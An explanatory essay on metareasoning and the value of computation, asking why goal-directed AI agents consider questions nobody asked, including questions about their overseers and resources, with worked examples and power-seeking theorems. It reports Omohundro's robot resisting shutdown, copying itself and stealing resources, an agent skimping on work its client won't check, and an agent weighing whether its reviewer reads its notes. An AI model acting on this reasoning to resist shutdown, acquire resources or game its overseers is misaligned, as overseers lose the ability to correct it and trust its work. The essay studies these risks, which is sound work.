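# How goal-directed agents come to think about questions nobody asked

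## What does it mean for an agent to choose what to think about?

Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning. It involves deciding which line of thought to follow next, and when to stop thinking and act. Everyone does it, and researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and decision theory study it. For example, a manager might have one hour before a meeting in which she must commit her firm to one of two suppliers. She could work through the second supplier's price list, reread both contracts, or rehearse her answers to the finance director. She doesn't have time for all three, and choosing well among them makes her likelier to pick the right supplier.

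In computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, so the manager is an agent, and a program can be one too. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the two kinds of thinking by the question each answers. Reasoning answers "what should I do?", and metareasoning answers "how should I decide what to do?"

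The second question arises only because agents have a limited capacity to think. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that much of what is distinctive about human intelligence comes from having a short life and a single brain of fixed capacity, which force people to be selective about what they compute. For example, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by 3.5 games to 2.5, it evaluated 200 million positions a second. Kasparov evaluated about three, according to figures cited by Callaway and colleagues, but he came close to winning because he mostly chose the right positions to evaluate.

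### What a thought is worth

The idea that an agent can choose its thoughts the way it chooses its actions came out of decision theory in the 1960s. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces it to Howard's 1966 work on how much a piece of information is worth to someone making a decision. Two years later Matheson applied the same calculation to computations, and the mathematician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to guide a chess program's search. Good later coined the term "type II rationality", which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*). Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes to the agent, weighted by their probabilities. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then developed the idea into a working theory, with an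 explicit model of what each step of thinking might reveal, in a series of papers and a 1991 book.

Hay and colleagues divide thinking into computations, steps that each take time or computing power and can change an agent's beliefs about its options. Reading one page of a price list is a computation, and so is simulating one line of play. Unlike an ordinary action, a computation changes what the agent believes but not the outside world. A gambler who tests slot machines loses money on every bad pull, so he soon avoids machines that look poor. Someone who imagines a bad move loses only the time it takes to imagine it, and Hay and colleagues point out that she should therefore be more willing to explore options that seem unpromising.

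The value of a computation is the expected value of the agent's best option after the computation, minus the value of its best option now, minus the cost of the computation. In symbols:

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_a U(a\mid b')\Big]-\max_a U(a\mid b)-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

Here $c$ is the computation, $b$ is the agent's current beliefs, and $b'$ is the beliefs it would have afterwards. $U(a\mid b)$ is how good the agent expects action $a$ to be, given beliefs $b$. The agent cannot know the result of the computation in advance, so the first term averages over the possible results, weighted by their probability.

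In a numerical version of the manager's choice, she is sure that supplier A would save her firm 50 (in thousands of euros). Supplier B would save either 20 or 70, which she thinks equally likely, so B is worth 45 on average. If she had to decide at once, she would take A and get 50. Working through B's price list would take twenty minutes and show her which figure is right. She would then switch to B if it saves 70 and stay with A if B saves only 20, so her average result after reading is 60, midway between 70 and 50. If twenty minutes of her hour are worth 4 to her, the value of reading the list is 60 − 50 − 4 = 6, and she should read it. If they are worth 12, the value is −2, and she should take A without reading the list.

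All of the gain comes from cases in which she changes her mind. Suppose B's two possible figures were 20 and 48. She would still learn a good deal about B from the price list, but B could never overtake A, so reading the list would gain her nothing and would be a net loss once the effort is counted. The same goes for studying a new import duty that adds the same amount to both suppliers' prices. She might learn something surprising about the duty, but she would still sign the same contract. A thought that cannot change any choice has no value to the agent, however interesting or uncertain its subject.

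Russell built this consequence into a program for the board game Othello. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (2013), a paper that dates from about 1990, he calls a position irrelevant if no change in its estimated value could alter which move currently looks best. His program skips irrelevant positions and keeps doing the computation with the highest net value. When no computation has a positive net value, it makes the best move it has found. Russell tested the program against alpha-beta search, the standard method, which looks ahead to a fixed depth and skips branches that cannot affect the result. Against a version that looked six moves ahead, his program won six games out of eight and examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million, a sixtyfold difference that is unlikely to be luck even in so few games.

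The formula above has a known weakness because it calculates the value of each computation as if no more would follow. Callaway and colleagues illustrate this with an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives, and who can run slow, noisy simulations of the damage to each. Failing to evacuate a city that the storm then hits does great harm. One simulation that predicts little damage may be too weak a reason to leave people where they are, so it has no value by the one-step formula, even though two or three that agreed might be reason enough. The full definition, due to Russell and Wefald, therefore counts the improvement from doing the computation and then continuing in the best possible way, and subtracts a penalty for the whole sequence. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever more thinking is worthwhile by the one-step rule, it is also worthwhile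 by the full calculation, so an agent that follows the one-step rule may stop too early but never thinks too long.

They also proved a limit on how much thinking is worthwhile. If every computation costs the same, an agent that chooses its computations perfectly will perform, on average, no more than the value of knowing everything relevant divided by the cost of one computation. For the manager, knowing B's true figure is worth 10, so at a cost of 4 per computation she should perform no more than 2.5 on average. A single case can take more. When each new piece of evidence cancels the last, an agent may rightly spend more on a decision than the decision was worth at the outset, because the time already spent can't be recovered and the agent is only choosing whether to perform the next computation.

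### Prompted and unprompted questions

An agent can do only a limited amount of thinking, and it can divide that thinking among questions of different origin. A prompted question is one that the agent's instructions or its user raised. If a manager's boss asks her to find out which supplier is cheaper, that question is prompted. An unprompted question is one that the agent takes up although neither its instructions nor its user raised it. While reading the price list, the manager might wonder whether she could get a meeting moved to tomorrow, or which figures the finance director is likely to check. The boundary is not sharp. Working out a bulk discount is an unstated part of comparing prices, and few people would count it as a separate question. The finance director's habits are a clearer case, because they don't affect which supplier is cheaper.

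Both of her stray questions bear on her choice of supplier. She wants an extra day because it would let her look into more options. Philosophers say that something has instrumental value when it is a means to some other goal, and money and time are the usual examples. The finance director is an overseer, which here means any person or system that grades, monitors, approves, corrects or can stop the agent. What he will accept affects whether her choice goes through, so thinking about him can change what she does. The formula for the value of a computation does not include who raised the question.

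### Planners and trained models

The theory describes an agent that weighs every possible thought correctly, but no such agent exists. Russell and Subramanian explain why in their account of perfect rationality, the classical standard on which an agent acts at every instant to maximize its expected utility. Choosing an action takes computation, and computation takes time, so in any environment of interest the agent acts too late to meet this standard. Good's type II rationality allows for the time, but the agent must then work out which computations are best, which also takes computation and is often harder than the original problem. An agent that always gets this right is still a useful idealization. Below, an ideal planner is an imagined agent with a fixed goal that always does the computation or action with the highest expected value.

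Some ordinary software comes close to choosing what to think about, within a narrow field. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) looks at tools that search for a good machine-learning method for a given data set. Each trial of a method is slow, so the tool has to decide which ones to try. One tool starts with methods that did well on earlier data sets. Another decides when to stop looking for new candidates and start choosing among the ones it has. The programmers gave these tools an objective and a procedure for pursuing it.

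A language model is made differently. It is the main example here of a trained model, a system whose habits of thought come from its training data and from rewarded practice. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, trained on more than 400 billion tokens. Griffiths estimates that a person talking without a break would need over 5,000 years to say as much. The second stage includes reinforcement learning, in which developers give the model tasks, score its outputs, and adjust it to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. No one writes a goal, or a formula for the value of a computation, into the model at either stage.

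Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is text they produce before they answer or act. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) credits the technique to Wei and colleagues, who described it in 2022. Everything the model has written so far affects what it writes next, so a passage in the chain of thought can change the final answer, and each token takes time and computing power. Such a passage is therefore a computation in Russell and Wefald's sense, and researchers have begun to treat it as one. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies their rule to these models, which should pursue the computation with the highest value, or stop thinking and act if none has a positive value. Models often fail to do so. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking, in which a model keeps reasoning after it stops being useful, as a failure of metareasoning.

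Reinforcement learning can teach a model some of this. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) had a model of 1.5 billion parameters begin its response to each mathematics problem by choosing to answer at once, reason briefly or reason at length. The reward favored each mode at a different response length, and a hard cap on tokens kept the modes distinct. The model learned to use all three, and its average response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. Its answers were more accurate in the two shorter modes than in the long one because it used the shorter modes for easier problems. It had roughly learned to think more when a problem needed it, without being given a way to calculate the value of a computation.

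Choosing which problem to think about is a much greater freedom than choosing how long to think about a set problem. AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, have more of this greater freedom. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested an agent designed to explicitly choose what to work on next. With three leading models and four benchmarks, it beat the same models under direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, and it often kept improving with more computing power where the others levelled off. The benchmark still fixed the overall question, but the agent did better by choosing its own next piece of work within it, which gives developers a reason to build agents that make such choices.

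An agent that chooses its thoughts by their value will consider any question, asked or not, whose answer could improve its choices enough to justify the time and computation spent on it. For a wide range of goals, such questions will include how to get more resources and what the agent's overseers will do. Both claims are about an ideal planner. We still need to ask how far they hold for models that nobody designed as planners and that learned their habits of thought in training.

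## Why would an agent take up questions nobody asked?

The reason an ideal planner takes up unprompted questions fits into three premises and a conclusion:

1. At each step the agent does the computation that it expects to add most to its goal, after subtracting the cost, and it stops thinking when no computation would add more than it costs.
2. How much a computation adds does not depend on who raised the question.
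3. At some point in the agent's work, a question that nobody raised would add more than it costs, and more than further work on the question that somebody did raise.
4. At that point, the agent takes up the question that nobody raised.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. People who expect advanced AI to be a passive tool reject premise 1, because they think a tool has no goal of its own. People who object that the agent was only asked to do a specific task, such as writing a report, reject premise 2. People who think ordinary jobs rarely leave anything important unasked reject premise 3. Whether premise 3 holds depends on the details of the job, so it helps to work through an example.

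### A report and its reviewer

Suppose an agent has to write a report that pays 100 if a reviewer approves it and nothing if she doesn't. The agent can write a long report or a short one. Some reviewers prefer thoroughness and others prefer brevity, and the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that this one prefers brevity. The chances that she approves are:

| | She prefers thoroughness (70%) | She prefers brevity (30%) |
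|---|---|---|
| Long report | 90% | 20% |
| Short report | 30% | 90% |

Nobody has told the agent what this reviewer likes or asked it to find out. If it doesn't consider her taste, it will write a long report, which is worth 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69, because a short one is worth only 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 90 = 48. If it first works out her taste, perhaps by reading her comments on earlier reports, it can choose the format she prefers. Her chance of approving is then 90% whichever kind of reviewer she is, so the report is worth 90. Answering the question is therefore worth 21, before subtracting the time and resources it takes.

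The agent could also spend its time polishing the report. Suppose polishing would add 5 to the expected payment and either activity costs 3. Thinking about the reviewer gains 18 after costs and polishing gains 2, so the agent thinks about its reviewer first and polishes afterwards if it has time. The figures would be the same if the agent's instructions had included the question about the reviewer, which is what premise 2 means in practice.

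The gain of 21 comes from the three cases in ten in which the reviewer prefers brevity. In those cases the agent switches to a short report, which raises its chance of approval from 20% to 90%. In the other seven it learns what it already expected and writes the long report it would have written anyway. The gain is $70p$, where $p$ is the probability that she prefers brevity. The question is worth 7 if $p$ is 10%, but only 2.8 if $p$ is 4%, which is less than the 3 the agent spends on it, so the agent drops it. The break-even point is 3/70, or about 4.3%.

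This formula holds up to a probability of 6/13, about 46%, where the two formats look equally good. The question is worth most at that point, about 32, because the agent is least sure which report to write. At higher probabilities the agent would write a short report by default, and the gain is $60(1-p)$, which falls below the cost at 95%. With these payments, the agent skips the question only when it is almost sure of the answer.

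The agent may not be able to work out the reviewer's taste for certain. If its conclusion is right with probability $r$, whichever kind of reviewer she is, then acting on it is worth $27+63r$. An agent that is right 80% of the time would get 77.4, a gain of 8.4, which is still more than it would gain by polishing. Thinking about her taste is worth more than polishing only if the agent would be right at least about three times in four. At two-thirds the gain falls to zero, and below that the agent does better to ignore its guess and write the long report.

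### When an unasked question is worth the thought

Small changes to the job can make the question worthless. If the client accepts only long reports, the agent will write a long one whatever it learns about the reviewer, so it would waste 3 by thinking about her taste. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives an extreme example from nature. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it now needs less. Bostrom also points out that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. If a colleague who knows the reviewer will tell the agent which format to use, it has no reason to work out her taste.

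The agent might also be able to suit the reviewer without learning what she likes. It could put a one-page summary in front of a full report, so that a reviewer who likes brevity can stop after a page and one who likes thoroughness can read on. If either kind of reviewer would approve this as readily as her favorite format, the agent gets 90 without knowing which kind she is. *Don't Look Now*, by the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Bernhard Salow, defends a general rule that fits this case: "make your act depend on the answer to a question". It argues that this rule should replace the usual advice to gather reliable information before a decision whenever it is free, and that gathering information is rational only when it is a way to follow the rule.

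Even when the answer would change what the agent does, the stakes may be too low to justify finding it. If the report paid 10 instead of 100, knowing the reviewer's taste would be worth 2.1, and the agent would not spend 3 to find out. The payment would have to be above about 14. For the same reason, many agents could sensibly skip a question Bostrom discusses, whether all their beliefs obey the laws of probability. If they do not, a bookmaker could offer the agent a set of bets that each look favorable but together guarantee a loss. An agent that never bets, or does not expect to meet such a bookmaker, has little to lose from the inconsistency and need not bother removing it.

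An agent has less reason to take up an unasked question when other work needs the same time. No reviewer will approve the report until it has the facts that either version needs, so an agent with time only to gather those facts or to think about the reviewer's taste will gather the facts. Once the report is nearly finished, further work such as polishing adds less, and thinking about an unasked question can be worth more. Hay and colleagues point out that the theory can include a deadline if the time already spent counts as part of the agent's situation. If the agent has time for only one more computation, thinking about the reviewer has to add more than the 5 that polishing would, so the agent does it only if the chance that she prefers brevity is above 7%, whereas 4.3% is enough if it has time for both. An agent with more time will take up less promising questions.

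Thinking also competes with action. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) treats a computation as an internal action, such as writing something to memory, that may use the same time and energy as an outward action, such as opening a door.

Questions compete for an agent's time, so their order of importance can change even when the questions themselves do not. Hay and colleagues show this with three options. Option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and option C has a known value. The agent can learn the true value of A or of B, but doing so subtracts 0.2 from its payoff. It starts out favoring B, which is worth 1 on average. If C is worth 0, the agent should ask about A, because it would switch to A if A were worth 1.5 but would keep B even if B were worth only 0.25. If C is worth 1, the agent should ask about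 B, because it would switch to C if B were worth 0.25. Learning about B then adds 0.375 on average before the 0.2 is subtracted, compared with 0.25 for A. A designer who wanted to list in advance the questions that deserve an agent's time would therefore also have to foresee all of its alternatives.

The agent must also be free to choose the question, and many programs that choose their own computations are not. Callaway and colleagues trained one to decide how long to deliberate before making a two-way prediction, such as whether a stock price will go up or down. At each step it could gather one more piece of evidence, at a penalty, or stop and predict. Its results were never more than about 5% below those of the best possible policy. But it could not wonder who would read its prediction, because the only computation it could choose was gathering more evidence. A language model that reasons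 in writing has many more choices, since it can write a sentence about anything. Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* describes a hypothetical way to limit those choices, a design in which an AI does not model some part of reality and does not want to.

A critic of premise 3 can describe plenty of jobs in which no unasked question is worth the trouble. For example, an employer might fix the format, describe the reviewer's taste in the brief, and set a tight deadline. It is harder to rule out every such question when a job is long and open-ended, because the agent makes many choices and only one question has to be worthwhile for the premise to hold.

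### Does an agent have to choose its thoughts this way?

Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, put forward the best-known objection to premise 1. He argued that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one for the user to follow or ignore. Google Maps isn't trying to maximize any single quantity, so he saw no reason it would trick anyone. He called such a system a tool, as distinct from an agent, which would carry out the best-scoring action itself. He thought we should expect advanced AI to work as a tool by default. If he is right, premise 1 is false of such systems, because they have no goal by which to rank the questions they might consider.

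The essayist Gwern Branwen replies to him in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that agents have an economic advantage, because a system that takes people to their destination is worth more to them than one that gives directions. He also argues that the skills an agent uses to choose actions help it to think, because it can choose which data to learn from, where to look, and how long to compute. For example, researchers who can stop a trial as soon as the evidence is clear often need only a fraction of the participants that a fixed-size trial would need. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to do nothing except communicate. This assumes, as he notes, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

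These are good reasons to let a system choose its own computations, but the gains come from choices made within a question that someone else has set. Researchers who end a trial early are still trying to find out whether the drug works, and that doesn't require them to think about the regulator's preferences. Similarly, the benchmark set the overall question for the agent in *Thinking Before Thinking*. So Gwern's argument supports premise 1 for computations within a task, but it gives developers less reason to let an agent think about anything it likes.

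Developers have already adopted the narrower version. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate software through its graphical interface, follows Russell and Wefald in weighing the benefit of a step against the time it takes. It applies this design principle to the model's own reasoning, solving problems with tools, gathering evidence, and checking outcomes. Some of these are not purely internal, since an agent may have to act on its surroundings to observe them. In the report example, going over the reviewer's old comments would be part thinking and part looking things up.

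Some philosophers dispute an assumption that lies behind premise 1 even for agents that do have goals, namely that free information never makes an agent's prospects worse. I. J. Good, who proposed using the value of computation to guide chess programs, also gave his name to the theorem on this point. An agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway, so on average it does at least as well by learning first:

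$$\mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_a U(a\mid b')\Big]\;\ge\;\max_a U(a\mid b)$$

In the reviewer example the left side is 90 and the right side is 69. Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem may be false. Richard Bradley and Katie Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide. Such an agent might believe only that the reviewer's chance of preferring brevity is between 2% and 60%. At 2% the question is worth 1.4, too little to justify taking it up, and at 60% it is worth 24, which is enough, so the calculation no longer settles whether to take it up. These objections concern when an agent should seek information, whether or not anyone asked the question.

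An agent could also have a goal without trying to maximize it. Someone who needs to catch a train buys one ticket, although a second ticket for a later train would slightly improve her chances of arriving. An agent that was content with any report worth at least 60 would write the long one immediately and never wonder about the reviewer. Premise 1 is false of that agent, because it stops thinking while a worthwhile computation is still available.

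A modest goal does not have this effect on its own. Bostrom imagines an agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected utility and wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check would help less than the one before, but the agent would go on checking as long as it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside. If every check has a downside, the limit that Hay and colleagues proved applies, and the agent eventually stops.

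### "Its instructions were only to write a report"

An ideal planner learns from its instructions that a report will earn 100 if the reviewer approves, and it uses that fact as it would any other. Its goal is the payment, which depends on her approval, so it loses nothing by thinking about something the instructions left out, such as her old comments. An employee who went through those comments could fairly be told that she was only asked to write a report, because she is supposed to know what falls outside her job.

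Who asked a question can still matter indirectly. An agent is often rewarded for answering the questions people put to it, and a boss who asks something has usually noticed that a decision depends on it. Both facts raise the value of working on that question, and the agent has already counted them when it compares that work with the alternatives. The philosopher David Thorstad defends a similar view of human thinking in *Inquiry under bounds*. He holds that an act is right if it promotes the most value, and that this applies to inquiry as it does to any other activity. On that view, a person who keeps working on an assigned question when another would do more good is making a mistake, whoever assigned it.

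Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI safety at the Singularity Institute, raised a further difficulty in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Karnofsky had sketched a tool as a program that finds the best action and then reports it to the user. Yudkowsky replied that a program could report the same finding in many ways and needs some standard for choosing among them. If the standard is how closely the user's beliefs end up matching the facts, the program must model the user and select the words that would produce accurate beliefs. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he ends his life in despair, which makes the prediction accurate and rids him of the disease at no cost. If the standard is how good the outcome is, the program might instead tell the patient something false that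 leads him to do what the program rates as good. In Yudkowsky's view, an instruction only to make suggestions is "just more English" until someone specifies what the program is to optimize.

His examples assume a program that searches widely for the report with the best effect on its reader. Google Maps ranks routes by distance and traffic, so it has no reason to consider the driver's psychology. An agent that gets a reward of 100 for adding up a column of figures correctly has no reason to consider anyone's psychology either, if a program checks the total. The question about the reviewer was useful because the reward depended on how a person would react. An agent rewarded for someone's approval has a reason to think about that person, even if its instructions don't mention them. Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* generalizes the point to any system that is good at exploiting whatever facts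 serve its objectives.

The conclusion may not hold for an agent whose goal covers its thoughts as well as their results. Suppose the agent counts taking up any question nobody raised as a loss of 30. Thinking about the reviewer would then leave it 12 worse off, so it polishes the report instead. This agent still chooses its computations by their value, as in premise 1, but premise 2 is false of it because that value now depends on who raised the question. A loss of only 10 would not change its choice, since thinking about the reviewer would still gain 8, against 2 for polishing.

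An agent that wants only to answer its assigned question well can still have reason to take up others. The manager who had to choose a supplier could have made a better choice with an extra day, so she had a reason to wonder how to get a meeting moved. To rule out such questions, her goal would have to be to answer only what her boss asked, with any straying counted as a failure. Even an agent with that goal would have to think about the people asking, at least enough to work out what they meant. The manager, for example, would have to decide whether her boss's question covered the bulk discounts he didn't mention.

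A reviewer who can read the agent's notes can have a similar effect from outside. Bostrom observes that the standard model of the value of information assumes that agents are not transparent to one another, which is often untrue. Suppose this reviewer rejects any report whose author tried to guess her taste, and the agent knows that she sometimes reads its notes. If the chance that she reads them is above about 18%, the agent does better to polish the report instead of guessing. But whether she will read them is another question that nobody asked, and the agent's best choice depends on the answer.

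Another way to avoid the argument is to replace premise 1 with a different rule for choosing thoughts. An approval-directed agent takes the action that it expects its overseer would rate highest if she considered it at length. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* returned to this older proposal in 2026, using human pride as its example. If the agent chooses only its outward actions by this rule, it still has reason to study its overseer, because it needs to predict her ratings. It avoids the argument only if it also chooses its thoughts this way, pursuing a line of thinking only when she would approve. Such an agent would look up the reviewer's earlier comments if she would be glad of it, but not if she would find it calculating.

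## Are questions about resources and overseers useful for most goals?

The report-writing agent had a reason to think about its reviewer because she decided whether it got paid. Agents with different jobs would often have a similar reason, and they might also gain by thinking about how to get more time or computing power. The usual argument for this is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few means, such as having resources or staying in operation, help with a wide range of goals. If the thesis is right, someone who doesn't know an agent's goals can still guess some of what it will think about.

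### From a chess robot to a list of questions

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play once it is switched off, so by its own standards it should try to prevent that. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he added that the robot would break into other machines to copy itself and would steal resources, because space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal. In a milder version in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot wants money for chess books and tutors.

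Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012 and listed five means he expected most intelligent agents to value: self-preservation, keeping their present goals, better cognition, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most adults file a tax return because failing to would cause trouble that gets in the way of other things they want, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. On his account, an agent with a goal and enough intelligence to see what would help can value money and survival without having an appetite for either.

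Omohundro and Bostrom were mainly concerned with what agents would do. Their reasoning also implies that some questions could be useful for an agent to consider, because each has possible answers that would change its choices.

Asking how to get more money, computing power or time is most useful at the start of a job, because the answer affects which method an agent should use. An agent with ten hours of computing time for a sales forecast might fit one simple model, but with a hundred hours it might do better to compare several detailed ones. Learning that it can't get more time is also useful, because the agent can then settle on the simple model.

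An agent can plan better if it knows whether it will keep operating. If it may have to stop at midnight, it should do the most valuable parts first, save its results, and leave notes for whoever takes over. If it expects to run all week, it can begin with slow groundwork. Omohundro's robot uses this knowledge to fight anyone trying to switch it off, but leaving good notes usually takes less effort. Notes may also serve the goal as well as fighting would, since Bostrom points out that software agents can make exact copies of themselves and so may have little reason to preserve any particular one.

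What an agent's overseer will approve, correct or stop affects how the agent presents its work and which steps it takes without checking first. Suppose a client asks an agent to "clean up" a spreadsheet of customers. She might want it to fix the spelling and column widths, or to delete customers who haven't bought anything for years. The agent can work out from her other requests that she probably means the spelling, and that she would be furious to lose the old customers. So it fixes the spelling, keeps a copy of the original, and asks her about the rest. She is better off because the agent considered what she would object to, even though she hadn't asked it to.

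Working out which rows a client is likely to check can also help an agent at her expense. An agent whose goal is an accurate spreadsheet would use the answer to take extra care over the rows she relies on, while one whose goal is her approval would skimp on the rows she never looks at.

### What the theorems prove

Generalizing from the chess robot requires some way to count goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) developed the first formal theory that does this. The paper uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The paper defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many reward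 functions.

Turner and colleagues prove that "most" reward functions favor keeping options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down or carry on, and carrying on lets it settle permanently in either of two other states. It cares only about its long-run average reward, so it heads for whichever of the three final states has the highest reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards 0, 1 and 2 to those states. Shutdown gets the 2 in two of them, so carrying on is optimal in the other four. If the agent had a thousand states to settle in, shutdown would be optimal for about one assignment in a thousand. "Most" here means that if you take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards, at least as many of the shuffled versions favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies is stuck in one final state, whereas a living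 player can reach thousands, so most reward functions favor staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's score.

The theorem about final states assumes a finite world that the agent can observe completely, a perfectly optimal policy, and an agent that weighs the distant future as heavily as the present. If the agent cared only about its next state, and every state's reward came from the same distribution, it would have no bias towards the larger set of options. Turner and colleagues add that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose a good reward function rather than a random one. They say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimality and extends the result to a wide range of decision procedures that a change of parameter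 can redirect from one outcome to another, including any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gets weaker results by drawing an agent's desires at random. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, that desires each possible outcome to some degree. The strength of each desire is independent of the others, and all outcomes are equally desirable on average. He proves that in any single choice between two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. That includes a choice between surviving and not surviving, if no further choices follow.

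When Sia has three or more options, Gallow finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. The value of an option with many possible results is an average over them, so it is less often the best available than an option with one certain result. The bias can be small. In his example, Sia chooses the three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that each of three options always has at least a 25% chance of being chosen.

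The bias can be much stronger when one choice leads to others. Suppose Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a later one. If there are five prizes and their values all come from the same distribution, today's is the best only one time in five, so Sia waits four times in five. By similar reasoning, Sia is more likely than not to keep its present desires in many simple cases, because if it changed them, it would choose by its new desires and might not pick the outcome it now likes best.

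Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better cognition. He uses a game of Russian roulette to show that a bias towards further choices is not a bias towards staying alive. The safe option ends the game, while a player who pulls the trigger and survives gets to choose again. All else equal, his hypothetical agent Sia will probably pull the trigger, because more of its possible plans involve doing so.

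Turner and colleagues' result is closely related to this bias towards further choices, since their agent can reach many other states while alive and none once dead. They differ more from Gallow over what an agent can care about. In their model, rewards depend only on the state the agent is in, but Gallow thinks a real agent might also care about what it has to do to get there. An agent that most wants to calculate the digits of pi, for example, might prefer not to stop calculating in order to turn humanity into computers.

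In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds more truth in the thesis. He treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. His random agents maximize expected utility, and he assumes almost nothing about how their goals arise except that no outcome is favored in advance. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, even at some risk of a bad outcome. With a little idealization, survival fits the pattern, because a living agent can do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore it.

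Most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no power ranking that covers every pair of positions can predict which one a random agent is likelier to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome to a 25% chance, with the remaining nine at about 8% each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the rest should take the first position, since it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants exactly one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. Without knowing which kind of goal an agent has, we can't say which position is more powerful in a sense that predicts its choice.

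Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict behavior best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. In a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things such as a quiet private life, the thesis may predict very little.

These doubts are about what an outsider can predict, so they weaken the claim about questions less. The agent knows its own goal and can work out which of the two positions would suit it. An observer who can't tell which one it will choose can still expect it to compare them, if the difference matters enough to justify the effort. Learning about options can also add to an agent's power before it acts. Turner and colleagues describe an agent with five possible destinations, two of which each require finding one particular action among an astronomical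 number. Until it finds those actions, it is effectively choosing among three destinations. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three is worth 0.75 on average and the best of five about 0.83.

### Thinking about a resource and going after it

Gallow points out that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars might help him with his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because earning the money would take more time than it is worth to him and he might fail. Wondering about it takes much less time. A person can privately spend a minute considering whether to ask for a raise and then go back to work.

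An agent needs less reason to think about a resource than to pursue it, because thinking takes less time and money. Suppose an agent planning delivery routes for a firm could apply for more computing time. The fees and delay of applying would reduce its payoff by 10. There is a 20% chance that extra computing would improve its routes, which would be worth 30. Otherwise the extra time would be useless. If the agent applied without thinking, its payoff would change by 0.2 × 30 − 10 = −4 on average, so it shouldn't. But if it could find out whether extra computing would help by thinking first, and this reduced its payoff by only 1, it would apply only when that was worthwhile and gain 0.2 × (30 − 10) − 1 = 3 on average. So it should consider the question, even though it will decide not to apply 80% of the time.

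More generally, let $p$ be the chance that the resource would help, $G$ the gain if it does, $C$ the cost of getting it, and $k$ the cost of finding out by thinking. Then applying without thinking beats doing nothing when

$$pG>C,$$

and thinking first beats doing nothing when

$$p(G-C)>k.$$

With the figures above, thinking first is worthwhile if the agent has more than a 5% chance of needing the time, while applying without thinking is worthwhile only if that chance is more than one in three. Thinking first remains the best option until the chance reaches 90%, when the agent should apply without thinking.

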